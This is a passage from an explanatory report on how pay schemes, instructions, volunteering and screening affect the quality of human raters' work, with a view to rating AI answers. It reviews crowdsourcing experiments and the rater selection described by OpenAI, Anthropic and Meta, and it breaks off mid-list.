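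To test the belief itself, they told half the workers in the proofreading experiment that finding at least one mistake would guarantee payment. Among workers offered no bonus, those with the guarantee found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it. Among workers who got the unconditional dollar, the difference was 1.3.

These figures don't entirely fit the model, which predicts that the unconditional dollar would have no effect on people with the guarantee. They imply that it raised the number of mistakes those people found by about 1.5. Perhaps they didn't quite believe the guarantee, or they worked harder because they thought the pay was fair. Ho and colleagues reject gratitude as an explanation because a surprise bonus worked no better than high pay announced in advance. That is evidence against an effect of surprise, but people may also respond to generous pay they knew about in advance.

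Workers who read in the guarantee that one mistake was enough may also have reasonably concluded that the customer did not need a thorough search. A developer that promises to pay raters regardless of what they submit should therefore make clear that it still expects careful work.

The other part of the explanation is whether effort improves the result at all. Ho and colleagues tried performance bonuses on two more tasks, and neither showed a clear gain:

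- **Copying out handwriting (220 people).** Workers without a bonus already got 95.2% of the words right. On the harder of two images, the bonus group scored 93.5% and the others 92.3%, a difference that could be chance.
- **Transcribing speech in heavy accents (400 people).** Workers without a bonus got only 75.4% of the words right, so there was plenty of room to improve. Bonuses for reaching 80%, 85% or 90% made no significant difference.

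The transcription result matters more for AI feedback. Paying people an extra dollar didn't help them with words they couldn't make out, because they lacked competence rather than effort. The same can be true of raters.

Ho and colleagues suggest a cheap way to predict whether a bonus will help. Before offering one, the customer gives the task to a few people at a fixed rate and plots the quality of their work against the time they took. Each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more mistakes found in proofreading and 0.17 more correct answers in the image task. Time and quality were not significantly related in the handwriting and speech tasks.

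A developer could also plot raters' accuracy on gold questions against the time they take, but the plot can mislead. Conscientious raters may both take longer and know more, in which case making others slow down would achieve little. Experts can be both quicker and more accurate, which would hide the benefit of extra time. It would be safer to give a random half of the raters a minimum reading time and see whether they are more accurate than the rest.

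### The size of the bonus and the pass mark

Bonus size helps explain why some experiments found no effect. Ho and colleagues offered proofreaders a bonus of $0.05, $0.50 or $1, on top of $0.50 base pay, for finding 75% of the mistakes that others found. The five-cent bonus did not improve the work. Across the amounts, each extra dollar of bonus was associated with 1.4 more mistakes found, though the gains flattened as the bonus grew.

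Ho and colleagues discuss an experiment by Yin and colleagues that found no difference between bonuses of 4, 8, 16 and 32 cents on a task with a one-cent base payment. Even the smallest bonus was four times the base payment, so it may already have led people to work as hard as they were willing to. Every group was offered a bonus, so the experiment could not show whether bonuses helped.

The pass mark mattered less than the models might predict. Workers offered a $1 bonus for finding 75% of the mistakes that others found caught 1.2 more mistakes than workers offered no bonus. With a pass mark of 25%, they caught 1.1 more, though this result was less certain. A pass mark of 100% was not clearly better than no bonus, perhaps because some workers gave up.

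The wording of the pass mark had a surprisingly large effect. Another group could earn the same dollar by finding at least five mistakes. Each article contained 20, so this was almost the same requirement as 25%, yet this group found 1.9 fewer mistakes than the 25% group. They also found about 0.8 fewer than people offered no bonus, although that difference could be due to chance. They read as far into the article as the others, so they had not simply stopped after the fifth mistake.

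Most likely, people asked to find five had a definite target, while those who had to find 25% of an unknown number kept looking to be safe. This fits the prediction that workers aim just above the pass mark, if that means the pass mark they imagine. Developers could therefore get more effort by basing the bonus on gold questions or other raters' answers than by setting a number that raters can count towards. Raters would then know less about how they will be paid, and some may find that unfair.

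The money for a bonus could also go towards hiring another proofreader. The conditional $1 bonus cost an average of $0.47 more per proofreader, and each found an average of 1.3 more mistakes. If two proofreaders each independently found 60% of the 20 mistakes, the second would add nearly five for $0.50. In practice the second would add fewer, because people tend to miss the same ones. Preference ratings can't be added together the way newly found mistakes can, but the developer still has to choose between paying one rater more and buying more ratings. Bonuses are most useful for reducing careless habits that raters share, because extra ratings don't correct those.

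### Paying people to match an expert or one another

Ho and colleagues also cite an experiment by Christopher Harris (2011) that is closer to rating AI answers than proofreading is, because proofreading has definite right answers. Workers on Mechanical Turk read 48 CVs for three management jobs and scored from 1 to 5 how well each applicant fitted the job. Harris compared their scores with those of a recruitment director with 14 years of experience. Everyone earned $0.06 per CV. Some earned another $0.06 for each score that matched the director's, some were told they would lose $0.03 for each mismatch, and some faced both a reward and a possible penalty.

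The director gave 17 of the 48 CVs a score of 4 or 5. Harris's accuracy figures imply that a typical worker without incentives gave such scores to about 12 CVs, five of which were among the director's 17. With the reward, workers still gave such scores to about 12 CVs, but nine were among the director's 17. The threatened penalty helped a little less than the reward, and adding it to the reward made almost no difference. Workers with incentives also spent longer on each CV.

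This effect is much larger than in the other experiments, which may be partly because the better-paid versions attracted more capable or ambitious workers. Harris ran each pay scheme as a separate task and doesn't describe assigning people to them at random. The workers were also scored against only one director's choices, and another director might have chosen differently. Still, the workers got no feedback on those choices during the task, so they couldn't learn the director's quirks. To match more often, they had to read more carefully or think harder about what a recruiter wants.

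In *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) tested fourteen social and financial incentive schemes on workers classifying a website's content. Most had weak effects. The two that worked were the Bayesian truth serum, in which workers also predict others' answers, and a penalty for disagreeing with other workers.

Shaw and colleagues point out that both schemes make workers think about how others will respond when money is at stake. That may lead them to set aside a hasty first impression and ask what anyone looking at the site would see. But a reward for agreeing with others should have had the same effect, and it did not clearly improve accuracy. The penalty may have worked partly because people dislike losing money they regard as theirs, or because it reminded workers that customers can reject their work.

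The bonuses were also only $0.03 on a base of $0.30, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of larger ones. Comparing so many schemes makes false positives likely. If thirteen useless schemes are each compared with a control group at the usual 5% significance level, there is about an even chance that at least one will appear to work.

A follow-up, *Comparing Person- and Process-centric Strategies* (2015), found that strategies aimed at workers, such as screening them, improved quality more than the truth serum did. Baseline quality had also risen since the earlier experiment, leaving less room for an incentive to improve it.

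Frank, Cebrian and colleagues ran the largest tests of the truth serum itself, reported in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*. They asked people to toss a coin five times in private and paid them a cent for every head they reported. In a control group of 2,032 people, 43% of the reported tosses were tails, while honest reports would have given about 50%. They told another 1,822 people that an algorithm would score their honesty and that the top third would get an extra $0.50. This group reported 47% tails, so the apparent lying fell by more than half.

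It is unclear how much of this came from the scoring rule. The researchers told people that scientists at MIT had developed a method for detecting truthful answers, which might by itself have made them more cautious. In a similar experiment with dice, people who could see the score attached to each option were not significantly more honest than people who only knew that a score existed. The control groups also had no chance of getting the $0.50. Reporting a coin toss takes honesty but no judgement, so the experiment doesn't show that the truth serum makes people read more carefully.

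Paying for agreement favours whatever answer people expect to be common. *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* (Faltings, Pu and colleagues, 2014) tested a remedy called the peer truth serum. A worker still has to match another worker to earn anything, but the payment is divided by how common the answer is. If 10% of answers to similar items are "dangerous" and 90% are "safe", a match on "dangerous" pays nine times as much as a match on "safe".

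Faltings and colleagues tested the peer truth serum by deliberately biasing workers' answers. Workers counted the cameras, phones and similar devices in a photograph of a crowd, where the right answer was 34. Without a hint, the average answer was off by about 1.1. When workers read in the instructions that such images contain 60 devices on average, the error rose to 5.6, and adding more workers would not have reduced it. The researchers report that the peer truth serum corrected the bias and improved accuracy by up to 80%.

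This is encouraging for preference comparisons, in which many raters share a bias towards longer answers. But in the experiment the researchers knew the exact bias because they had told everyone the same false figure. Real raters have a mixture of biases that the developer has to estimate from their answers. The researchers also had to replace the formula with simpler approximate payments because the theory is hard to explain to workers. And raters who all agree to give the rarest answer would earn the most, a problem that Faltings and colleagues propose to reduce by keeping the frequencies secret.

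### Clear rules and accuracy pay

A bonus can only help raters who know what the developer wants. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) compared the effects of money and better instructions. They asked 307 people on Prolific to judge whether the building entrances in 100 photographs were barrier-free for a wheelchair user.

Some people received only a general standard, that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. Others received detailed rules: the entrance must have no steps, a doorstep of up to 2 cm is acceptable, and a ramp must have a handrail. A third group received these rules without the handrail requirement or the 2 cm limit. Half the people in each group could also earn a £3 bonus, two-thirds of the base pay, if at least eight of ten randomly chosen answers were right.

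| Condition | Accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| General standard | 74.9% | 2.56 |
| Detailed rules | 85.6% | 2.95 |
| No bonus | 78.2% | 2.47 |
| Bonus | 80.1% | 3.14 |

The rules improved accuracy more than five times as much as the bonus did and added less time. Across 100 images, the bonus produced about two more right answers and took raters 67 more seconds, or about 35 seconds per extra right answer. The rules produced nearly eleven more and took 39 more seconds, or under four seconds each. At these accuracy rates, about two-thirds of the people offered the bonus would have earned it, so each extra right answer also cost the researchers roughly £1. Writing rules takes time too, but a developer has to do it only once.

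Raters given the full rules did better partly because the researchers used those same rules to decide which answers were right. A rater who had only the general standard could reasonably judge that a gentle ramp without a handrail was accessible, but would be marked wrong. Raters given incomplete rules, which also left out the handrail, did little better than those given the general standard. Laux and colleagues reply that the rules came from German building codes and that they do not want a variety of opinions on accessibility.

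For AI feedback, the objection matters when a developer wants to learn what raters think, because detailed rules would replace their opinions with the developer's. When the developer wants raters to apply its own definition of a harmful answer, the rules are meant to make them do so. In that case, the experiment suggests writing better instructions before paying for more accuracy.

People with both the detailed rules and the bonus were the most accurate, at 86.7%, but took 3.4 seconds per image. The bonus had a statistically significant effect only among people with the detailed rules, but it raised their accuracy by only about two percentage points, much the same as its average effect across all the instructions. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that money works only when people know what to do.

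### Whether small payments displace other motives

Some psychologists argue that payment can make people try less. On this view, people who do a job out of interest or a wish to help begin to see it as a way to earn money, and work less hard if the pay is low. If so, developers might do better to offer no bonus than a small one.

The standard evidence comes from *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), in which students in Israel answered 50 questions from an IQ test. All of them received a fixed fee, and some also received a tenth of a shekel (a few US cents), one shekel or three shekels for each right answer. Students who received the smallest payment did worse than those who received no payment per answer, while larger payments improved performance. Gneezy and Rustichini also found that students collecting donations put in more effort for no pay than for a small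 payment.

Gneezy and Rustichini consider several explanations. The students may have found a payment of a few cents an answer insulting. Or they may have inferred from it that each answer was worth very little, when they would otherwise have assumed that the fee they had already received covered answering the questions properly.

A re-analysis quoted by Decision Science News, a research blog, compares the effect of pay with the differences between students. The median student got 24 questions right with the tiny payment and 37 with one shekel. That difference of 13 is as large as the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the one-shekel group, which were 28 and 41. The best and worst students on the same pay differed by as much as 34. On a test like this, choosing the right people could matter at least as much as choosing the right payment.

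Online experiments have not clearly shown that small payments do harm. The five-cent bonus that Ho and colleagues offered to proofreaders had little or no effect in either direction, and the same was true of most of the three-cent bonuses that Shaw and colleagues tried. These experiments differ from the Israeli one, however, because people on Mechanical Turk are there to earn money and may have had little other motive to lose.

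Rogstadius and colleagues (2011) found that higher pay on Mechanical Turk did not improve the quality of the work, but describing the task as helping others did. They found no sign that payment weakened this effect, and the two motives seemed to reinforce each other. Ho and colleagues suggest that pay made no difference to quality because the task was easy enough to do well even for very little pay.

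Laux and colleagues cite several reviews that combine many studies on pay and performance. The reviews agree that financial incentives improve performance on uninteresting work but disagree about interesting work. Rating AI answers could be either. Choosing between two nearly identical product descriptions for the hundredth time is dull, and a bonus is unlikely to make it less enjoyable. But a paediatrician may review medical advice because she wants to protect children, and a bonus of a few cents an answer could weaken that motive by suggesting that the developer cares mainly about speed. For such raters, a good fixed fee is probably safer than a token bonus.

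### From short tasks to long AI answers

Most of these experiments used tasks that took a few minutes and had answers the researchers already knew, so they are good tests of whether money makes people work more carefully. Their results should apply best to mistakes that any careful reader would notice, such as an answer that contradicts itself or ignores part of the question. If a rater misses these mistakes by skimming, a well-designed bonus will probably help.

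The size of the effect is much harder to generalise to skilled raters. Skimming saves raters of long answers much more time, so the bonus may have to be larger. Experts also earn far more per hour than the workers in these experiments, so an extra dollar that doubled or tripled a proofreader's pay would matter little to a physician.

One-off jobs also give people little time to learn how to exploit a bonus, for instance by recognising the gold questions. These experiments don't show whether a bonus draws effort away from unmeasured work. The proofreaders only had to find spelling mistakes, and the researchers counted them all.

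Experiments that use AI answers don't always test pay. Liu and colleagues compared gold questions with attention checks in an experiment on Prolific, but everyone could earn a bonus, so the results don't show whether the bonus improved the ratings.

A direct test would randomly assign raters of AI answers to a fixed fee or a bonus, and judge them on items that don't count towards the bonus. In the experiment with building entrances, accuracy varied between people with a standard deviation of about eight percentage points. With that much variation, a test would need about 300 raters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gain in accuracy. Finding 600 physicians would be expensive. Having each physician work under both schemes, in random order, would require fewer physicians, because it would compare each person's work with and without the bonus.

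## Studies comparing paid workers with volunteers

Nearly everyone in the pay experiments worked for money, so those experiments are weak evidence about what happens when a developer pays nothing. Other researchers have given the same task to paid workers and to volunteers, though none of these studies used AI answers. The volunteers usually did at least as well as the paid workers, and sometimes much better. But they also tended to know or care more about the subject, and most of the studies can't separate the effect of that from the effect of pay.

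### Searching for planets under three pay schemes

Planet Hunters is a website where volunteers help astronomers find planets around distant stars. The Kepler space telescope measured the brightness of more than 160,000 stars about every half hour, and the site shows the measurements as graphs. When a planet passes in front of its star, the star dims and the graph dips. A planet the size of Jupiter blocks about 1% of the light from a star like the Sun, and one the size of Earth blocks about 0.01%, so a planet is easy to confuse with the star's ordinary flickering.

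Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013), in *Volunteering Versus Work for Pay*, gave Mechanical Turk workers graphs that volunteers had already examined. Of the 1,000 graphs, 250 contained artificial dips, so the researchers knew the right answers. Workers drew a box around each dip they saw and could stop at any time, up to a limit of an hour or 200 graphs. The researchers randomly assigned each worker to be paid per graph, per minute or per box, whether or not their answers were right.

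In a pilot, pay rates were set so that a worker who behaved like the average volunteer would earn $4.80 an hour under any scheme. But workers paid for each box drew 1.96 boxes per graph, compared with 1.25 for volunteers and about 1.45 for the other paid groups. They made nearly $11 an hour, and a few made more than $30. Workers on the piece rate hurried and made about $8. On web forums, people compared their earnings and wondered why the job paid some of them so well.

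Mao and colleagues then cut the pay rates per graph and per box and repeated the experiment with 356 new workers. In the table, precision is the share of boxes that contained an actual dip, and recall is the share of actual dips that people boxed.

| Group | Precision | Recall | Boxes per graph | Seconds per graph | Earnings per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid by time | 0.713 | 0.497 | 1.35 | 35 | $4.80 |
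| Paid by graph (piece rate) | 0.660 | 0.454 | 1.38 | 21 | $5.58 |
| Paid by box | 0.635 | 0.485 | 1.90 | 28 | $4.80 |
| Volunteers | 0.656 | 0.518 | 1.25 | – | – |

Hourly earnings were now similar, but each group still did more of whatever it was paid for. Piece-rate workers spent the least time on each graph and completed the most graphs in a session. Workers paid by the box drew about 40% more boxes than those paid by time but found no more of the dips, so most of the extra boxes must have been wrong. The graphs are ambiguous, and someone who earns two cents for every dip may honestly see more of them. Workers paid by time took the longest and were the most accurate, but they were inactive for 15% of the session, compared with 10% in the other groups.

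This supports the suggestion from the five-hour shift example that a developer can get more careful work by dropping the piece rate, without offering a bonus. But at these speeds, a graph cost about 4.6 cents under hourly pay and 3.3 cents under the piece rate, so the same money would buy 14 piece-rate judgements for every 10 hourly ones. The extra judgements might not make up for the lower accuracy, because piece-rate workers did worst on the hardest graphs and probably missed many of the same dips. The researchers also needed safeguards, so they made everyone spend at least five seconds on a graph, allowed no more than eight boxes, and ended a session after three minutes without activity.

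When workers stopped, the researchers asked them why. The most common reason, in about a fifth of the cases they classified, was worry about the quality of their own work. Fewer than a tenth complained about the pay. Some of the worried workers feared that the researchers would reject their work, and others didn't want to submit bad data. A developer that doesn't tell new raters how well they are doing may lose some of the conscientious ones.

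The comparison between the pay schemes is fairly reliable because workers were randomly assigned to them. The comparison with volunteers is much weaker. The volunteers had a different tutorial and a different way of drawing boxes, and some were asked extra questions, so their time per graph isn't comparable. The researchers also used the volunteers' earlier answers to remove some especially confusing graphs, which may have made the volunteers look better. The paid workers had only just learned what a dip was, while the volunteers included dedicated amateur astronomers, some of whom wrote their own software to analyse the data.

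Even so, the volunteers were about as accurate overall as the paid groups. The main difference was that the volunteers' accuracy fell less as the graphs got harder. Their precision was worse than that of workers paid by time or by graph on the easiest graphs, but better than that of workers paid by graph or by box on the hardest ones. Experience would explain this at least as well as the absence of pay.

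### How Quizz finds people who know the answers

Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich (2014), in *Quizz*, describe a system that recruits enthusiasts through online advertisements, whereas Planet Hunters relies on them to find the project themselves. The advertisements invite people to test their knowledge of a subject, such as disease symptoms, and those who click get a series of multiple-choice questions. Some are calibration questions, another name for gold questions, and others are open questions, whose answers the organisers want to learn. The organisers pay for the advertisements but do not pay the users.

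To compare users, the system needs a measure that rewards both knowledge and persistence. It uses information, measured in bits, where one bit is what you learn from a reliable answer to a question with two equally likely answers. If a question has n options and a user picks the right one with probability q, each answer is worth

log₂ n + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂((1 − q) / (n − 1))

With two options, a user who is always right gives 1 bit of information per answer, and one who guesses gives 0. A user who is right 90% of the time gives about 0.53 bits, and one who is right 70% of the time gives about 0.12. One answer from the better user therefore gives as much information as about four and a half from the weaker one. The advantage is larger when all the answers are to the same question, as in the earlier majority-vote example, because they partly repeat each other's information.

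The system multiplies the information per answer by the number of answers to get the user's total contribution. Because q, the user's probability of answering correctly, is unknown, the system starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. It updates these probabilities after each calibration question and uses them to compute the average information per answer. A user with 9 right answers out of 10 then contributes about 0.41 bits per answer, and one with 90 out of 100 contributes about 0.51.

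After every answer, the system chooses what kind of question to ask next. An open question brings in new information immediately, while a calibration question helps show how far to trust all the user's earlier answers to open questions. The choice also depends on the risk that the user will leave, which rises after a wrong answer and after a question that gives no feedback.

Quizz then reports each user's contribution to Google's advertising system, as an online shop would report the value of a sale. The advertising system then targets people similar to those who contributed most. It began placing the medical advertisements on health sites such as Mayo Clinic's, where it reached keen, knowledgeable readers of health information who were not doctors. Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich had expected that finding willing people with medical knowledge would be impossible.

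To test the targeting, they ran two campaigns for one quiz with the same budget and advertisements. The targeted campaign used keywords about the quiz's subject and reported back on users, while the untargeted one used keywords from all the quizzes and reported nothing. About the same number of people clicked on each, but the targeted campaign produced 2,866 answers and the untargeted one 279. The targeted campaign yielded about 12 times as much information in total, mostly because it produced more answers. Its average answer was only about 20% more informative.

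A second pair of campaigns differed only in whether the advertising system tried to maximise clicks or information. The one aiming for information produced 42% more answers and 63% more information. The researchers worked at Google, which sells the advertisements. Each comparison used only one pair of campaigns, so the exact figures may not carry over to other subjects, but the effect of targeting is too large to be due to chance.

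### Who stays and who leaves

Unpaid Quizz users who did badly tended to leave, while those who did well kept answering. For comparison, Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich hired workers on Mechanical Turk at five cents a question and on oDesk, a freelance marketplace, at $5 to $15 an hour. Both groups could earn a bonus based on their score. Most of the paid workers were barely better than chance but kept answering anyway. The best of them was right 68% of the time.

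This self-selection could greatly increase the share of information that comes from better users. Suppose that each mistake gives an unpaid user a 50% chance of leaving. A user who is right 90% of the time will give 20 answers on average, which together provide about 10.6 bits of information. One who is right 70% of the time will give about seven, which provide 0.8 bits. The better user therefore contributes 13 times as much information, but would contribute only four and a half times as much if both answered the same number of questions.

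However, some of the pattern in Quizz would appear even if all the users were equally good. If everyone were right 70% of the time and left after their first mistake, people who gave one answer would score zero and people who gave ten would score 90%, purely through luck. Quizz users didn't all leave after one mistake, but mistakes made them more likely to leave, so their scores exaggerate how much better the persistent users were. A fairer test would ignore the early answers and score those who stayed only on their later ones.

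The paid and unpaid groups were also recruited differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of payment. The unpaid users came through advertisements on medical sites, which reached people who knew the subject, while the paid workers came through job listings open to anyone seeking paid work. Paid workers took about a minute over each question and unpaid users usually took less than ten seconds, which suggests that the unpaid users already knew the answers. Paid workers recruited from the same medical sites might have done just as well as the unpaid users.

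Paid workers will leave if staying is no longer worth it to them, as many did in the caption experiment once they fell below a pass mark they could see. Workers in the Quizz comparison had no pass mark and earned their basic pay however badly they did. Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich suggest withholding pay from anyone below a set score, but they did not test this.

Advertising for these volunteers cost about $441 across eight quizzes and brought in some 37,600 answers, at just over a cent each. Since many of those answers came from weak users or were used for calibration, settling one open question with 99% confidence cost $0.16 on average. The cost ranged from $0.02 for disease symptoms to $0.54 for matching singers with songs, where few people knew enough different kinds of music. The best of the paid workers cost about $0.15 per question for the same level of confidence, excluding any bonus,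 but the others cost more.

### Feedback that keeps good users

Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich also varied what users saw after each answer. The table gives the estimated effect of each kind of feedback.

| What users saw | Number of answers | Total information |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | +15% | +23% |
| Only whether they were right | No clear change | +2% |
| How many other users got it right | +3% | +10% |
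| Their own information score | +10% | +4% |
| Their own number of correct answers | +9% | −2% |
| Their rank by percentage correct | −7% | −5% |

Showing the correct answer worked best, probably because many users had come to learn something. Showing users how many questions they had answered correctly brought in more answers but less information, apparently because it encouraged weak users to continue. A score based on information did not have this problem.

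Rankings helped at first, when it was easy to reach the top, but discouraged people once the leaders were far ahead. In a small follow-up, a ranking that covered only the previous week increased participation compared with an all-time ranking.

Only some of this applies to preference comparisons. A developer can show raters the correct answer to a gold question and explain it, for instance by mentioning infant botulism, but then can't test them on that question again. For most comparisons, it could show only how other raters voted, which would teach raters to predict the majority.

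### Why the gap varies so much

Several other studies have compared paid workers with volunteers directly. In *An investigation of unpaid crowdsourcing*, Borromeo and Toyama (2016) used two tasks, judging whether students' comments about a mathematics professor were positive, negative or neutral, and copying the details of research papers into an index. In *Performance of Paid and Volunteer Image Labeling in Citizen Science*, Gandhi, Spatharioti and colleagues (2022) analysed a project in which people looked for signs of wetland loss or restoration in aerial photographs of Louisiana. In *Comparing Generic and Community-Situated Crowdsourcing for Data Validation*, Rubya, Numainville and Yarosh (2020) had people decide whether web pages listed Alcoholics Anonymous meetings.

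| Task | Paid accuracy | Volunteer accuracy | Who the volunteers were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging students' comments | 76.1% | 76.3% | People who answered appeals on social media and by email |
| Indexing research papers | 27.1% | 89.6% | Members of the laboratory that needed the index |
| Finding signs of wetland change | 70.4% | 89.6% | People recruited through an environmental charity and science groups |
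| Recognising pages that list meetings | 56.4% | 72.1% | Members of an online recovery community |

Pay made no visible difference in the comment-judging task, which requires only ordinary reading. The large gap in the indexing task mostly reflects competence, because a third of the papers were in Japanese, which the volunteers could read and most of the paid workers presumably could not. Effort also mattered. About 20% of the paid answers were random or made no attempt at the question, while the volunteers, 20 students and a professor, would be using the index themselves.

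In the wetlands project, the paid workers were barely more accurate than answering "no" to every photograph, which would have been right 67.1% of the time. They received a flat $1.30 however many photographs they labelled, and nobody checked their work before paying them. Each photograph also had far more votes from volunteers than from paid workers, but cutting the volunteer votes to the same number lowered the volunteers' accuracy by only three points. When Gandhi and colleagues applied the Dawid-Skene method, the paid workers' accuracy rose by 12.5 points, which suggests that careless workers caused much of the gap between the two groups. However, the method made the volunteers' results worse, so it doesn't always help.

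A second set of photographs supports the volunteers less than it seems to. Experts sided with the volunteers on 74.6% of the photographs on which the two groups disagreed, but answering "no" every time would have matched the experts on 75.9% of those photographs.

The study of recovery meetings comes closest to separating knowledge from pay, because it included a third group: Mechanical Turk workers who said they belonged to a recovery fellowship and answered three screening questions. They judged 60.5% of the pages correctly, only four percentage points better than the unscreened workers and well below the volunteers. Unpaid members may try harder, or many of the paid workers who claimed to be members may not have been. Of the 660 people who took the screening test, 480 passed, although only about one American in 250 belongs to Alcoholics Anonymous, and anyone could have looked up the answer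 to the one factual question.

The volunteers were also more willing to admit that they didn't know, choosing "not sure" for 9.5% of pages, compared with 2.1% for the unscreened workers. These pages didn't count towards accuracy, but that explains little of the gap, because the volunteers' accuracy would still have been about 70% if they had guessed on them. Raters of AI answers would benefit from a "not sure" option too, especially if choosing it didn't reduce their pay.

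The difference in label quality between paid workers and volunteers can disappear when researchers check both groups in the same way. In *Project RISE* (2020), both groups looked for factory smoke in short video clips, and each task contained four gold questions. Volunteers and the paid workers who passed this filter produced labels of similar quality. The paid workers earned about $15 an hour.

In *Evaluating the impact of digital filters on the aesthetic appeal of photographs*, Povoa (2014) asked volunteers on Facebook and paid workers from the job site Microworkers to rate the beauty of photographs. This task has no right answers, which makes it more like a preference comparison. Povoa removed people who failed simple questions about what they had seen, worked at a very erratic pace or gave every photograph the same score. This removed 27.8% of the volunteers who had finished a set and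 34.3% of the paid workers. The difference could easily be due to chance, so the study is not evidence that paid raters take much less care. It is also not evidence that they have worse taste, because the checks measure effort.

Volunteers may do better than paid workers on harder tasks. Gandhi and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Krause and Kizilcec in which paid workers and volunteers labelled simple images equally well, but volunteers were better at describing websites. The volunteers were playing a game while the paid workers did the task in its plain form, so here too the groups differed in more than pay.

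To isolate the effect of pay, researchers would have to recruit everyone through the same appeal and then offer money to a random half. Without such an experiment, the safest reading is that recruitment and checking matter more than whether people are paid. A developer that hires from a general marketplace, pays regardless of quality and checks nothing will probably get worse ratings than it would from interested volunteers.

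### Problems with relying on volunteers

Volunteers arrive more slowly than paid workers. Paid workers finished judging the students' comments in 2.9 hours, while volunteers took 44.8 hours. Rubya and colleagues needed about two months to recruit some 450 volunteers, two weeks to recruit a similar number of screened paid workers, and one week to recruit more than 1,000 unscreened ones. *Project RISE* attracted 60 volunteers in its first year. Such delays matter more to an AI developer, which needs fresh ratings each time it trains a new model, than to a charity mapping wetlands.

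Many volunteers also leave early. In Povoa's study, 32% of the Facebook volunteers finished a set of 20 photographs, compared with 67% of the paid workers. Part of the difference arose because the application asked for permission to see personal data and post on people's behalf, which 29% of the volunteers refused. Among those who accepted, 45% of the volunteers and 77% of the paid workers finished.

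In the wetlands project, many volunteers labelled fewer than ten photographs each. Volunteers who could see a count of how many they had done out of 387 labelled 135 on average, twice as many as those who could not. Adding a count is an easy improvement, although the researchers didn't show it to paid workers because some might have thought they had to complete the whole set.

Volunteers are hard to assess because they tend to leave early. The average Quizz user answered only nine questions in total, far fewer than a reliable test requires. Quizz can still combine answers from many users whose ability is uncertain, because several people answer the same question and Quizz weights each answer by the evidence of that user's ability. But a developer that wants to know whether a particular volunteer is a good judge will usually have too few answers to tell.

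Volunteers also differ from the general public. Gandhi and colleagues cite research showing that volunteers in public science projects are overwhelmingly white and educated, while Mechanical Turk workers are about as diverse as internet users in general. This does little harm when people are looking for planets, because people of any background can spot the same dip in a star's brightness. It matters much more when they are judging whether a joke is offensive or how cautious medical advice should be. People with strong views about AI may be especially keen to volunteer, and a developer could mistake their preferences for everyone's. A developer that pays raters can at least recruit more people from missing groups.

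Volunteers can cost more than paid workers. Rubya and colleagues paid the recovery community's website $6,000 to advertise their study, or about $13 per volunteer, and the volunteers received nothing. The paid workers cost just over $3 each, including the marketplace's fees.

Using volunteers is harder to defend when a company benefits. Volunteers on Planet Hunters add to public knowledge, and those who labelled the wetlands were helping a charity, but an AI company would be selling a product that volunteers had improved. Some people would still be glad to help, perhaps because they enjoy it or want medical chatbots to be safer for children, and it is fine to accept a few minutes of their time if they know what it is for. But a company that depends on hours of skilled or tedious work should pay for it. Relying on unpaid work also makes the group less representative, because some people can't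 afford to do it.

Unpaid work is not always voluntary. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), a survey of research on language technology, counts students who label data for a course assignment as unpaid, alongside volunteers and researchers who label their own data. Students may find it hard to refuse a professor, so their willingness to take part is weak evidence that the arrangement is fair.

A company could recruit the way Quizz does and still pay people, though none of these studies tried combining the two. It could advertise a short quiz on sites that paediatricians or well-informed parents already visit, explain the right answers, and then offer hourly paid work to those who did well. The quiz would be unpaid, so people who knew little about the subject would have no financial reason to continue.

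## How AI developers and their suppliers select, check and pay raters

In their published accounts, AI developers describe more ordinary hiring than Quizz's, although they could use its method too. They find raters through freelance marketplaces or through suppliers, which are companies that recruit raters and sell their work to developers. In 2022 and 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each explained how they chose raters for a major model. Much less information is public about the people who train today's leading models. It comes mainly from research projects' accounts of their own recruitment, job advertisements and journalists' interviews with raters.

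### Screening at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hired about 40 raters for InstructGPT through Scale AI, a supplier, and Upwork, the freelance marketplace that used to be oDesk. Ouyang and colleagues describe four checks on applicants:

1. Applicants marked which prompts and answers were sensitive, meaning likely to stir up strong negative feelings, and the researchers compared these marks with their own.
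2. They ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers again compared the results with their own.
3. They wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7.
4. They listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

The researchers looked for about 75% agreement on the first two checks and a score of 6 on the third, but they treated these thresholds as flexible and used their judgement to make the final choice. OpenAI used the fourth check to build a varied team indirectly, because it could not legally choose contractors by demographic background.

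OpenAI also hired a second group from the same places without screening them, to find out whether people who had not trained the system would like its answers too. These unscreened raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened ones. The gap is probably too large to be due to chance, and there is no sign in these figures that screening made raters more consistent with one another. But the comparison isn't a fair test of the screening, because the two groups may have judged different items, and because OpenAI was selecting for agreement with its researchers and for sensitivity to harm. Raters chosen to notice different kinds of offence may well disagree more.

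Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, chose its raters without testing their ratings. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the researchers invited Mechanical Turk workers in the United States with a strong record to chat with a model and pick the better of two answers at each turn. About 20 people produced some 80% of the data. The researchers read these people's conversations, since writing was easier to check than judgement, and kept those who wrote with the most sophistication and variety, on the theory that they would also be better judges of an answer.

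When the researchers later compared the raters' choices with their own, the two matched only about 63% of the time. That corresponds to a kappa of about 0.26, on the same assumption that gave 0.45 for InstructGPT's raters. This low agreement doesn't support the theory, but it doesn't refute it either, because the people the researchers passed over might have agreed with them even less. The researchers didn't expect raters to check facts, and raters often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work.

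Anthropic found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on Upwork, where it could pay by the hour, than on Mechanical Turk, where it paid by the task. But the Mechanical Turk workers were much faster and produced about 80% of the data. One version of the model took longer to respond, so these workers completed fewer tasks and earned less per hour. Anthropic raised their pay after they pointed this out.

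Meta, which owns Facebook, set the most formal tests. *Llama 2* (2023), its report on a family of language models, lists four:

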